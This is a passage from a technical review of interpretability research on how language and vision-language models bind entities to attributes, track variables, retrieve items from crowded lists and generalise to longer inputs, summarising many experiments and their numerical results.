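A model may also hold information that it can't use in this way. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or honesty. From the activations at the end of each sentence, they could read the traits of both the current character and the previous one, which were encoded in largely unrelated directions. The model used the information about the previous character to answer questions such as "Who came after Alice?", but not to name the tall character, even though the activations contained the answer.

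This counts against the model on the role test, because the same trait takes a different form depending on whose description the model is reading, and only one form works for ordinary questions. It may also explain why the open models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested did little better than chance on sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where the word "food" has to belong to two people at once. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled these sentences correctly.

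### Learning to follow variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how such a mechanism develops during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights on short programs. Each program had 16 lines that set a variable to a number or to another variable, and a final line that asked for a variable's value. For example, if k = 2, j = k and w = j, then w is 2. Finding that value required following up to four assignments, and the programs included chains of assignments that did not affect the answer.

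The model learned in three phases. It first learned only that the answer should be a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% by favouring numbers from the first two lines, where longer chains often started. Much later in training, it learned to follow the assignments, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

Activation patching showed the number moving from one assignment to the next across the layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests the model reused part of the procedure. But the model kept its earlier shortcut for answers on the first line and used the general method when the shortcut would fail. A model can therefore score almost perfectly without using the same rule every time.

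Wu and colleagues also found separate groups of directions for numbers and for variable names. Exchanging only the number directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and exchanging the name directions did so in 87%. The name directions are less abstract than binding IDs because they identify particular letters. All 26 letters appeared in training, and every program had the same number of lines, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work with new names or longer programs.

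The training data seems to determine whether a network learns abstract labels. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens instead of real words, with new pairings in every sequence. When any token could be an entity or an attribute, swapping the binding IDs changed the answer as predicted 100% of the time. When each token always had the same role in training, this fell to 44%. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it was 23%.

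A network of MLP layers with no attention also reached 100%, although Greff and colleagues had expected such networks to struggle with binding. Its task was easier than a language model's because it received only two pairs and a question, always in the same positions. Li and Webb don't know how the network implements the labels.

### Changing a binding

Bindings in real text also change, for instance when two people exchange seats. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models prompts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The prompts then include an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, followed by a question about what is in R.

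The models seem to leave the original pairs as they are and redirect the lookup when the question comes, whereas a program with a database would update the records for both boxes straight away. If R and S have labels 1 and 2, the model changes the requested label from 1 to 2 and retrieves the sock from where the prompt first mentioned it.

Several results support this. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, information about the sock went from its first mention to the answer without passing through an updated record for box R. Patching the activation at the end of the swap sentence mainly affected the answer for the box in the question, whereas patching at the answer position had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The mechanism is also fairly compact. With 38 of the model's 672 attention heads active, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for 38 randomly chosen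 heads.

Oh and Demberg then shifted the labels in the queries, keys, or both of the heads that determine where the answer is retrieved from. Shifting only one should redirect attention to the other pair, while shifting both should cancel out. The table shows how often the most-attended label switched.

| Labels shifted in | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
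| Random direction | 6% | 12% |
| Queries | 47% | 6% |
| Keys | 31% | 36% |
| Both | 12% | 27% |

Gemma partly shows the predicted pattern. In Llama, changing the queries had no more effect than a random direction did, and the effects of changing both sides didn't cancel out. These effects are much weaker than the almost complete reversal that Feng and Steinhardt produced, possibly because Oh and Demberg changed only one group of heads, while Feng and Steinhardt changed the vectors that every head reads. The labels may also take a form that simple averages don't capture.

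The main experiments used a single swap. The results were similar with more boxes and an additional irrelevant swap, but a long series of relevant swaps would be harder. If each swap adds another step to the lookup, as each assignment did in the programs of Wu and colleagues, the number of layers would limit how many swaps a model could follow without writing out its steps.

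## What happens to binding when a prompt holds many entities

Most experiments on binding IDs used prompts with only two or three pairs. With a longer list, the model has to fit more labels into vectors of the same size, so the labels overlap more and are easier to confuse. Such interference between stored items is called crosstalk, and researchers were calculating its effects long before transformers existed.

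### Crosstalk between stored pairs

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out how much crosstalk his own binding scheme would produce. In the earlier example, the matrix T was the sum of one outer product for each person and food. With more pairs in the store, multiplying T by the vector for pie gives

T·pie = (pie · pie) Ann + (jam · pie) Pete + (tea · pie) Tim + …

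Each person is retrieved in proportion to the overlap between their food's vector and the vector for pie. The table shows the store as pairs are added one at a time, using food vectors of only two numbers each.

| Pair added | Food vector | Who loves pie? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, pie | (0, 1) | Ann |
| Pete, jam | (1, 0) | Ann |
| Tim, tea | (0.6, 0.8) | Ann + 0.8 Tim |
| Joe, ale | (0.8, −0.6) | Ann + 0.8 Tim − 0.6 Joe |

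A different query can sometimes remove the crosstalk. If the store holds only Ann with pie and Tim with tea, multiplying T by (−1.33, 1) returns exactly Ann, because this vector has a dot product of 1 with pie and 0 with tea. Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every item as long as no item's vector is a combination of the others. But at most d items can meet this condition in a space with d dimensions, and adding a new food to the store can change the right query for pie.

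Larger spaces have less crosstalk, since two random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. Smolensky measured crosstalk by adding up the sizes of all the overlaps, ignoring their signs. He acknowledged that this was very conservative, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If the people's vectors also point in unrelated directions, the unwanted part of the answer has a length of about √((n − 1)/d) for n pairs, while the right answer has a length of 1. The next table compares the two measures for 100 dimensions.

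| Pairs stored | Sum of overlaps, ignoring signs | Length of the unwanted part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.99 |

By Smolensky's measure, crosstalk becomes as large as the right answer at 13 or 14 pairs, and quadrupling the number of dimensions only doubles this limit. By the other measure, the limit is about 100 pairs and grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Even at this limit, Ann may still be the closest match, because the crosstalk is a mixture of many people. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) supports the second, more optimistic result for related schemes that add random vectors together.

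A tensor product accepts any number of items but gradually gets worse at returning all of them, which Smolensky called graceful saturation. A computer memory with 20 slots, by contrast, holds 20 items perfectly and has no room for another. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found that language models' accuracy also declines gradually as a prompt assigns values to more entities. A gradual decline could have many causes, so the particular wrong answers a model gives are better evidence of crosstalk than its error rate.

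### Three ways to retrieve a bound item

A transformer keeps each word at its own token position instead of adding all the pairs into one matrix, so attention has to find the right position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied how models do this in lists of up to 20 entity groups. In one example, the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" is followed by the question "What does Tim love?" A model could find the answer in any of three ways.

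In positional retrieval, the model locates Tim in the fourth group and returns that group's food. Earlier work on binding IDs and lookbacks explained retrieval this way. In lexical retrieval, the model looks for the food whose vector carries the name "Tim". In reflexive retrieval, it follows a pointer directly to the word "tea".

The model uses a reflexive pointer because a token can't attend to later tokens. The vector at "tea" can hold a copy of the earlier name "Tim", which is enough to answer "What does Tim love?" lexically, but the vector at "Tim" can't hold the word "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at the position of "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model copies this pointer from the earlier "tea" to the end of the question and follows it back to "Tim".

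In an ordinary prompt, all three routes lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the end of this question into the same place in the first prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each route should then lead to a different food.

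| Kind of retrieval | What the copied activation holds | Predicted answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | – | tea |

### Crowding in the middle of the list

Most experiments used 20 groups with two or three entities each, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the answer depended almost entirely on position when the copied activation pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, position explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. Answers that matched none of the three predictions came mostly from groups near the copied position and became rarer with distance.

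Crosstalk between neighbouring labels would produce this pattern. The earlier calculation for two labels suggests why the ends of the list are less affected. The table shows the share of attention that reaches the right group, assuming again that the score for a match is ten times the dot product of two labels and that the labels are evenly spaced along a quarter of a circle.

| Groups in the list | First or last group | Middle group |
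|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 66% | 49% |
| 10 | 36% | 22% |
| 20 | 19% | 10% |

A group in the middle of the list has close neighbours on both sides, while a group at either end has them on only one. The difference between middle and end groups is much larger in Gemma than in this calculation, so Gemma's labels are probably not evenly spaced. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found support for this when they trained simple classifiers to predict a group's position in the list from the activations. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list.

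Lists with more groups are also longer, and length alone might make the labels less distinct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore added filler text to lists of 3 to 19 groups to make them as long as a list of 20. The filler changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups mattered much more than the number of words.

In the middle of the list, the model compensated with the other two kinds of retrieval, and word order determined which one it used more. It relied mainly on the reflexive pointer when the question asked for the first entity in a group, mainly on lexical retrieval when it asked for the last, and on both for an entity in between. This fits the attention-based explanation, since only a later entity can carry the name of an earlier one.

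The 20% figure measures how often the model follows position when the copied activation makes the three signals point to different answers. It doesn't mean that the model gets 80% of ordinary questions about the middle of a list wrong. When the researchers made position agree with the lexical or reflexive signal, the model consistently gave the answer that both predicted. The blurred position label becomes a problem mainly when the other signals are weak or point to the wrong answer.

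### Evidence for the reflexive pointer

In the first patching experiment, the model answered "pie", but the copied activation could have held either a reflexive pointer to that word or the word itself. To find out which, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, a food that didn't appear in the first prompt. If the activation held the word, the model should now answer "cod".

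The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the earlier activation, but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later, so it could name a food absent from the prompt. The earlier activation must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt. In such cases the model relied on position and often chose a neighbouring group. In their lookback experiments, Prakash and colleagues found a similar switch from a pointer to a word within a few layers.

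In a second test, the researchers blocked attention between particular words. For questions that depend on the reflexive pointer, they stopped the entity in the question from attending to its earlier appearance in the list and to the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions that the model could answer lexically, they stopped the entity in the question from attending to any entity in the list, and accuracy stayed at 90%. This makes sense because lexical retrieval needs only a name, which is already in the question, while the pointer exists only in the list.

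### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula that predicts how strongly the model favours the entity in each group. For group i, the score is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex[L] · (1 if i = L, otherwise 0) + w_ref[R] · (1 if i = R, otherwise 0)

where P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on P. It raises the scores of P's neighbours as well as P's own. Its width σ depends on where P is in the list:

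σ = α(P/n)² + β(P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. The lexical and reflexive terms are spikes that raise the score of a single group. An exponential function then turns the scores into probabilities, as in the toy matrix for the reversal curse.

To fit the formula, the researchers patched Gemma's activations 150 times for every combination of P, L and R, which gave 8,000 average probability distributions. They used 70% of these for fitting and half of the rest for the final test. They measured the fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows the results for a task about musicians, broken down by which entity in the group the model was asked for.

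| Version of the formula | First entity | Second entity | Third entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with position as a spike | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive signals only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Position alone, as a spike | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

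The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the older view that position alone picks out one exact group. That view does worse than giving every group the same probability, because it rules out neighbouring groups that the model often chooses. When modelled as a bell curve, position still reaches 0.69–0.84 without the other signals, so the older view was wrong mainly about how precise the positional signal is.

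The formula describes the model's average behaviour and doesn't predict each answer. For 20 groups it has 44 adjustable numbers, which is few for 8,000 distributions, but it doesn't describe how the network computes the signals. It also adds the signals together, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that they interact. A lexical signal had more effect when its target was close to the positional signal's target, and less when it was close to the reflexive signal's target.

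The mixture appears in several models and tasks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found it in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. They tested two of these models on ten tasks, with subjects ranging from chemistry experiments to Python dictionary entries. Varying the wording from group to group made no difference. They fitted the formula only for two smaller models, where it scored between 0.92 and 0.96.

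These results limit how far a binding ID can serve as a variable. In a short list, the label alone identifies the right pair, whatever the pair contains, but in a crowded list the model also needs signals tied to particular words. Those signals were always available in these experiments because every entity in a list was different. If two people in the list were called Ann, the name would point to two groups, and the model would have to use the blurred positions or other details to tell them apart.

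### Images with several objects

Objects in an image often share a colour or a shape, so images are a natural test of binding when features repeat. Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Some, including OpenAI's CLIP, compress a whole image into a single vector, so they have much the same problem as Smolensky's store.

According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), CLIP-type models reliably recognise single concepts such as "red" or "square" but struggle with their combinations when a scene contains several objects. Their embedding vectors contain some information about the objects, which classifiers can often recover. In small models trained from scratch, binding generalised to new objects when the training data covered enough combinations, so using a single vector does not make these failures inevitable.

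*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) estimates that the summary vector of an image holds less than half of the information about which features belong together. The information it does hold is largely quadratic, meaning it depends on products of pairs of features. A tensor product also has this form, since each of its entries is a number from one vector multiplied by a number from the other.

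Most vision-language models that can hold a conversation instead cut the image into patches and pass a vector for each patch to a language model. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave one of these models, Qwen2-VL with 7 billion weights, a grid of coloured objects and a caption describing all but one, and had it describe the remaining object. The model first computed that object's location, then used the location to retrieve its colour and shape. The location acts as a label, much like a binding ID. In a related task with four objects, swapping the location labels of two objects made the model report the other object's colour 93–99% of the time.

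Assouel and colleagues then compared two kinds of grid, one with objects that shared many features and one with more distinctive objects. In a third condition, they patched the model's activation on the first kind of grid, replacing the vector at the end of the caption with an average vector for the same location, taken from the distinctive grids. The table shows how often the model described the missing object correctly.

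| Objects | Distinctive features | Shared features | Shared features, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The patch recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak location labels cause a substantial part of the errors. The other half may arise when the model retrieves the features, or the average vector may be an imperfect substitute. Assouel and colleagues tested only this model, and they don't know why shared features weaken the labels.

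### Why shared features cause confusion

The way models encode objects offers a partial explanation. Suppose that a model represents a coloured shape by adding a vector for the colour to a vector for the shape, and that all these vectors have the same length and are at right angles. Two objects that share one feature then have a cosine similarity of

(red + square) · (red + circle) / 2 = 1/2

if each feature vector has length one. Objects with nothing in common have a similarity of 0. Giving every combination its own direction would avoid the overlap, but the model would lose the common format that Greff and colleagues wanted to preserve.

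*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL mostly uses shared feature vectors to represent objects. The similarities between its object representations correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared features, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from a separate code for each combination of features. When the model searched a scene for a particular object, it attended mainly to other objects that shared a feature with the target.

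Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, linked this overlap to mistakes. They estimated a direction for each coloured shape in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3 by averaging activations over images of single objects. To check the method, they steered the models by replacing one colour's direction with another's, which changed the colour the models reported in photographs 85–96% of the time.

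They then showed the models scenes with 2 to 40 shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. Accuracy fell as the target's direction overlapped more with that of the most similar other object. Across groups of trials, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. When the overlap was high, models tended to miss a purple heart that was there, or to report one in a scene that contained only a purple star and a blue heart. Psychologists call the second kind of mistake an illusory conjunction, and people also make it when they see a scene only briefly.

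A model that makes this mistake directly fails the crowding test, because it has the right features in the wrong combination. But the correlations don't prove that overlap is the only cause. A scene with 40 shapes is more likely to contain a close match than a scene with two, so part of the effect could come from the number of shapes. Correlations between averages also tend to be stronger than correlations across individual trials.

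### Looking at one object at a time

People avoid many of these mistakes by attending to objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to do something similar by listing each object's coordinates, colour and shape in turn before answering. They compared this model with a version trained to answer immediately.

In the search task, both versions trained on scenes of 50 objects with at most one target, and both became nearly perfect. When a scene contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that wrote out coordinates continued to do well. In a counting task, both trained on scenes of up to 10 objects. On scenes with more objects, the version that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy, while the other generalised well. The version that answered directly had apparently learned patterns specific to its training scenes.

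Writing coordinates also changes how a model processes the image. In Molmo, a model already trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model wrote the other object's coordinates. The written list thus divides a crowded scene into a series of simpler lookups, much as writing out the intermediate name helps a model chain two facts. However, the method needed generated training examples for each task.

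Some newer models manage crowded scenes without this special training. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) found that when GPT-4o had to find a combination of features, it became less accurate as the number of objects rose. Wick's *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (June 2026) compared GPT-4o with more recent models. The models had to say whether an image contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The scores are for images with 32 letters.

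| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Every model scored perfectly when all the other letters were black, so colour alone identified the target. The low scores of GPT-4o and o4-mini therefore came from the need to combine colour and shape. However, these models hardly ever reported a red T that wasn't there. They mostly failed to find the target, which is a different error from attaching one letter's colour to another letter's shape.

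GPT-5.5 seemed to search the crowded images step by step. When the red T was present, its written reasoning grew by about five tokens for each additional letter, but it barely grew when colour alone was enough. Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate with a median of about five tokens per image, so a long written search isn't always necessary. Each score covers only 50 images, and 98% means one mistake, so the test can't rank the best models or show how many letters they could handle.

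## Binding on inputs longer than those seen in training

A longer prompt usually holds more entities, but length can cause trouble in other ways too. There is more text between the entities, and a question may take more steps to answer. Take this short program:

x = 7, y = x, z = y

To work out z, a model has to trace z to y, y to x, and x to 7. Wu and colleagues call the number of steps the referential depth, which is 3 here. The program can grow in three ways.

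| What grows | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bindings | Add p = 4, q = 9, r = 2 and so on | Labels overlap and the model confuses neighbours |
| Tokens | Put a page of unrelated text after "x = 7" | Positions fall outside the range seen in training, and attention spreads over more tokens |
| Steps | Add a = z and b = a, then ask for b | The model runs out of layers |

Python gives the right answer in all three cases because it finds x by name, however many other variables there are, and follows as many assignments as needed. A transformer that follows one assignment per layer will fail on a long enough chain, even when every binding is clear.

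Extra text can weaken even a lookup that makes no use of position, because attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens. Suppose that the right token scores 10, as in the earlier examples, and every other token scores 0. With n tokens, the right one receives this share of the attention:

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

If one token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, softmax gives it 96% of the attention in an input of 1,000 tokens, 69% in one of 10,000 and 18% in one of 100,000. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, point out that this share shrinks as the input grows in any model whose attention scores have an upper limit.

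### Adding filler text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested much longer prompts, with up to 500 tokens of filler between entity groups. The filler consisted of sentences such as "this is a known fact" that introduce nothing to track. Making the prompt ten times longer hardly changed how the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 retrieved entities. As they added more filler, lexical retrieval weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, even though the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 filler tokens, the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

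Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these changes may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts. The longest prompts exceeded Gemma 2's context window of 8,192 tokens, so the last result may be partly due to positions the model never saw in training.

This experiment measured which signal the model followed, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how often models answered correctly. They listed the bindings, added a block of unrelated filler tokens, then asked for one of the values. With eight bindings and no filler, recall across eight open models ranged from 0.27 to 0.96. With 256 filler tokens, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, with a median of 0.20. Picking one of the eight values at random would score 0.125.

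A block of 256 tokens is far shorter than the texts these models trained on, so unfamiliar length can't explain the drop. Crowding can't fully explain it either, because filler also reduced recall when the list held only one binding. Across twelve models, the median drop in recall with one binding was 0.14, ranging from 0.02 for a Qwen2.5 model to 0.54 for a small Pythia model.

Filler could make it harder to keep bindings apart, or it could make the whole list harder to reach. In the second case, filler might lower recall from 1.0 to 0.8 for one binding and from 0.5 to 0.4 for eight. Recall is worse at both sizes, but going from one binding to eight still halves it. Ravulapalli and Chadha's results are compatible with this pattern. Filler roughly halved the number of bindings the models could handle when they measured recall against recall without filler, but the number barely changed when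 they measured it against recall of a single binding after the same filler. As they point out, recall scores alone can't show whether a model has lost a value or still holds it but fails to retrieve it.

The two experiments measured different things and also placed the filler differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread it between the groups, while Ravulapalli and Chadha put all of it between the list and the question.

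### Positions a model has never seen

Length generalization is success on inputs longer than any in training. It is hardest for models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text. A model trained on 40-token sequences never updates its vector for position 41, just as training on "Tom Mary" never changed Mary's row in the toy matrix. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a small transformer of this kind fell to about 20%, no better than guessing, once sequences were longer than 40 tokens.

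RoPE, the position scheme in many current models, avoids the problem of missing position vectors because it makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. A long input can still contain distances that never came up in training. The same problem affects labels that mark the order of pairs. If no training prompt had more than eight pairs, nothing in training would have led the model to learn a label for the ninth.

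*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a 12-layer transformer. Each training prompt listed up to eight coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assigned an item to each shape. The model had to name the item that went with a given colour. It was always right on lists of up to eight shapes but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones.

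Activation patching showed that the model relied almost entirely on position. If red was in the second pair, the model selected the item whose shape also came from the second pair, so it could answer correctly without recording that the circle was red.

Buzeta and colleagues then continued training with pictures of the shapes in place of the written descriptions, and later mixed the two. No example had more than eight shapes. Because a picture takes up many tokens, they also trained versions with filler tokens to check whether a wider range of positions alone could explain any improvement. The table shows accuracy on written lists of more than eight shapes.

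| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% |
| Text with filler | 57.5% |
| Text and pictures | 69.5% |
| Text and pictures with filler | 83.6% |

Training on a wider range of positions helped, but training on pictures helped more. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help predict the answer. The model switched to matching by content, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lexical retrieval, and kept doing so when it was given text again.

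Buzeta and colleagues call this strategy "symbolic", but it depends on particular words, so it is less like a variable than the strategy it replaced. The earlier strategy used a more abstract label, which failed on longer lists in this experiment.

A similar difference appears in larger models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which can process images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, while the text model it was built on scored 62.6%. Qwen3-VL also relied more on lexical retrieval than the text model did. This shift was much smaller in the two previous generations of Qwen. Training on images may not be the only difference between the models in each pair.

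### Counting places and matching names

Urrutia and colleagues compared position and content more directly by training 12-layer transformers on two versions of the same puzzle. In the number version, each number is how many places the model must go back. In the letter version, the second letter of each pair is the first letter of the next pair to find, much as a reader who sees "z = y" looks for the line that defines y. Both versions took one to four steps.

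The researchers then lengthened the sequences with extra symbols that the task did not require. Accuracy on the letter version stayed above 90% up to a length of 850, which is 53 times the training length. On the number version, the model hardly generalised to longer sequences.

Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference by the gap between the highest attention score and the second highest. If the gap is close to zero, the model can't tell the right token from the runner-up. For simple attention layers that they designed to solve each version, they proved that the gap at sequence length n is at most

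number version: 2π²/n²

letter version: 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

where ω is 2π divided by the number of letters, and θ is the angle by which RoPE turns a vector for each step in position. For the number version, the limit falls from 0.077 at length 16 to 0.002 at length 100. For the letter version, with eight letters and a value of θ taken from the trained model, it falls only from 0.26 to 0.13. If θ is zero, so that position has no effect, the limit doesn't fall at all.

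GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same contrast on one-step puzzles when they answered without reasoning first. With 100 symbols, all three scored below 10% on the number version and above 65% on the letter version. These models trained on far longer texts, so they struggle with the number version because they have trouble counting places precisely, not because the length is unfamiliar.

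### Which tasks should extend

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised form of attention generalises to longer inputs under certain conditions. The main ones are that each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens and that these tokens are close together.

They tested the first condition on real transformers with a task in which some bits are marked and the model must predict whether the number of 1s among them is odd. A model trained on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, with up to eight marked bits, was almost perfect on sequences of 500 tokens. With more than eight marked bits, accuracy dropped quickly, even on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens.

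According to the theory, adding filler to the program at the start of this section doesn't change which tokens matter, although it can move them too far apart. But adding the steps a = z and b = a raises the number of assignments needed for the answer from three to five, so a model that has to answer in one go faces a new problem even though the program is only slightly longer.

Other proofs concern how long the training examples need to be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) showed that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when its behaviour on them can be simulated by its behaviour on the shorter inputs it trained on. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studied transformers with limited numerical precision and no position signals. If two of these give the same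 output for every input up to some length C, they give the same output for inputs of any length. A model that has learned the right behaviour up to length C has therefore learned it for all lengths, but there is no such guarantee if training stops short of C.

In practice a model sees only a sample of the possible inputs. Henry and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for their guarantee is proportional to

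1 / P(at least C successes in K trials)

where K is the greatest length in training and each trial succeeds with probability 1/s, for a vocabulary of s symbols. Take C = 10 and s = 2. If the training examples go up to length 10, the expression equals 1,024. If they go up to length 20, it is only 1.7, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples needed about 600-fold. The short examples are inefficient because very few of them reveal how the task behaves at greater lengths. For realistic models, the value of C that the proof supplies can be enormous, so the formula is more useful for comparing training sets than for choosing a length.

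### Following longer chains

Even short chains of lookups can be hard for a transformer to learn. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers to find an earlier occurrence of a token, read the token after it, and repeat this up to three times. With a single lookup, 5 of 27 combinations of model size and position scheme generalised from inputs of size 32 to size 256. In a separate test where input length stayed the same between training and testing, a four-layer model learned two lookups only at the smallest input size, 8, and never learned three.

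Five of the six theories of transformers that the researchers applied to this task predict that it should be easy. Most such theories describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Urrutia and colleagues' model did learn up to four steps, perhaps because it had 12 layers and each of its puzzles had only one possible path. The same few tokens keep recurring in Altabaa and colleagues' sequences.

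Altabaa and colleagues found no position scheme that worked for every task. Schemes based on relative position worked for single lookups, but on one task that involved matching brackets, the model generalised only when it had no position signal.

Urrutia and colleagues tested longer sequences but not longer chains, partly because their puzzles would have run out of letters. The closest evidence comes from state tracking, where a model applies a series of operations to a starting state. A longer input therefore also means more steps. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that models which run the same layers repeatedly generalised to substantially longer series, while larger transformers with a fixed number of layers gained much less. Running the layers a moderate number of extra times at test helped further. Accuracy still approached chance on much longer series,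 and the best results required each operation to be a single unit.

A model can also get around its limited number of layers by writing out the steps. If it writes "b is a, a is z, z is y, y is x, x is 7", each step takes only one lookup, however long the chain is. But the text gets longer, so the model may have more trouble finding the right place in it.

Golowich and colleagues addressed this second problem with position coupling, which gives related tokens the same position number. To reverse a three-letter string, for example, the method numbers the letters 1, 2, 3 in the input and 3, 2, 1 in the output. Matching letters share a number however long the string is. In a program, the right numbers depend on the assignments, so the researchers trained the model to predict a position number along with each token it generated.

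With written steps and predicted position numbers, the model followed chains of assignments in inputs up to three times as long as those in training. Removing either made it generalise much less well. All the chains had two to five steps, so this test also does not show whether the method works for longer chains.

In a related task, the model had to say whether a string of bits contained an odd number of 1s, writing intermediate answers as it went. It generalised further when it wrote an answer after every bit than after every two, three or four bits, though this required more text.

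Written reasoning also helps large language models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five without reasoning, and none met their 90% threshold on inputs of size 128, even for a single lookup. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size, including lookups of one to three steps.

Such results don't show whether a large model can follow chains longer than any in its training data, because outsiders rarely know what that data contains. The model may also have learned to handle longer inputs from other tasks. Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related one, using arithmetic, string editing and maze tasks. The models could then handle longer inputs on the first task. This transfer tended to be stronger when the two tasks used the same attention heads.

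## Whether larger models make these failures disappear

The first tests of the reversal curse, in 2023, used GPT-3 and GPT-4. Later models do much better on reversed facts, especially if they reason in writing before they answer. But part of the improvement may come from their training text rather than a new ability to reverse facts. Whether size also helps with binding depends on the model family and how researchers measure binding.

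### Stored facts and recalled facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts missing from a model's weights from facts the model stores but fails to recall. One of the facts was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

To find out whether the weights contained a fact, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they left out the passage and asked four questions. Two followed the order of the text ("Who was the bassist?") and two reversed it ("Which band did Bobby Paterson form?"). They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered all four correctly in more than half of its attempts.

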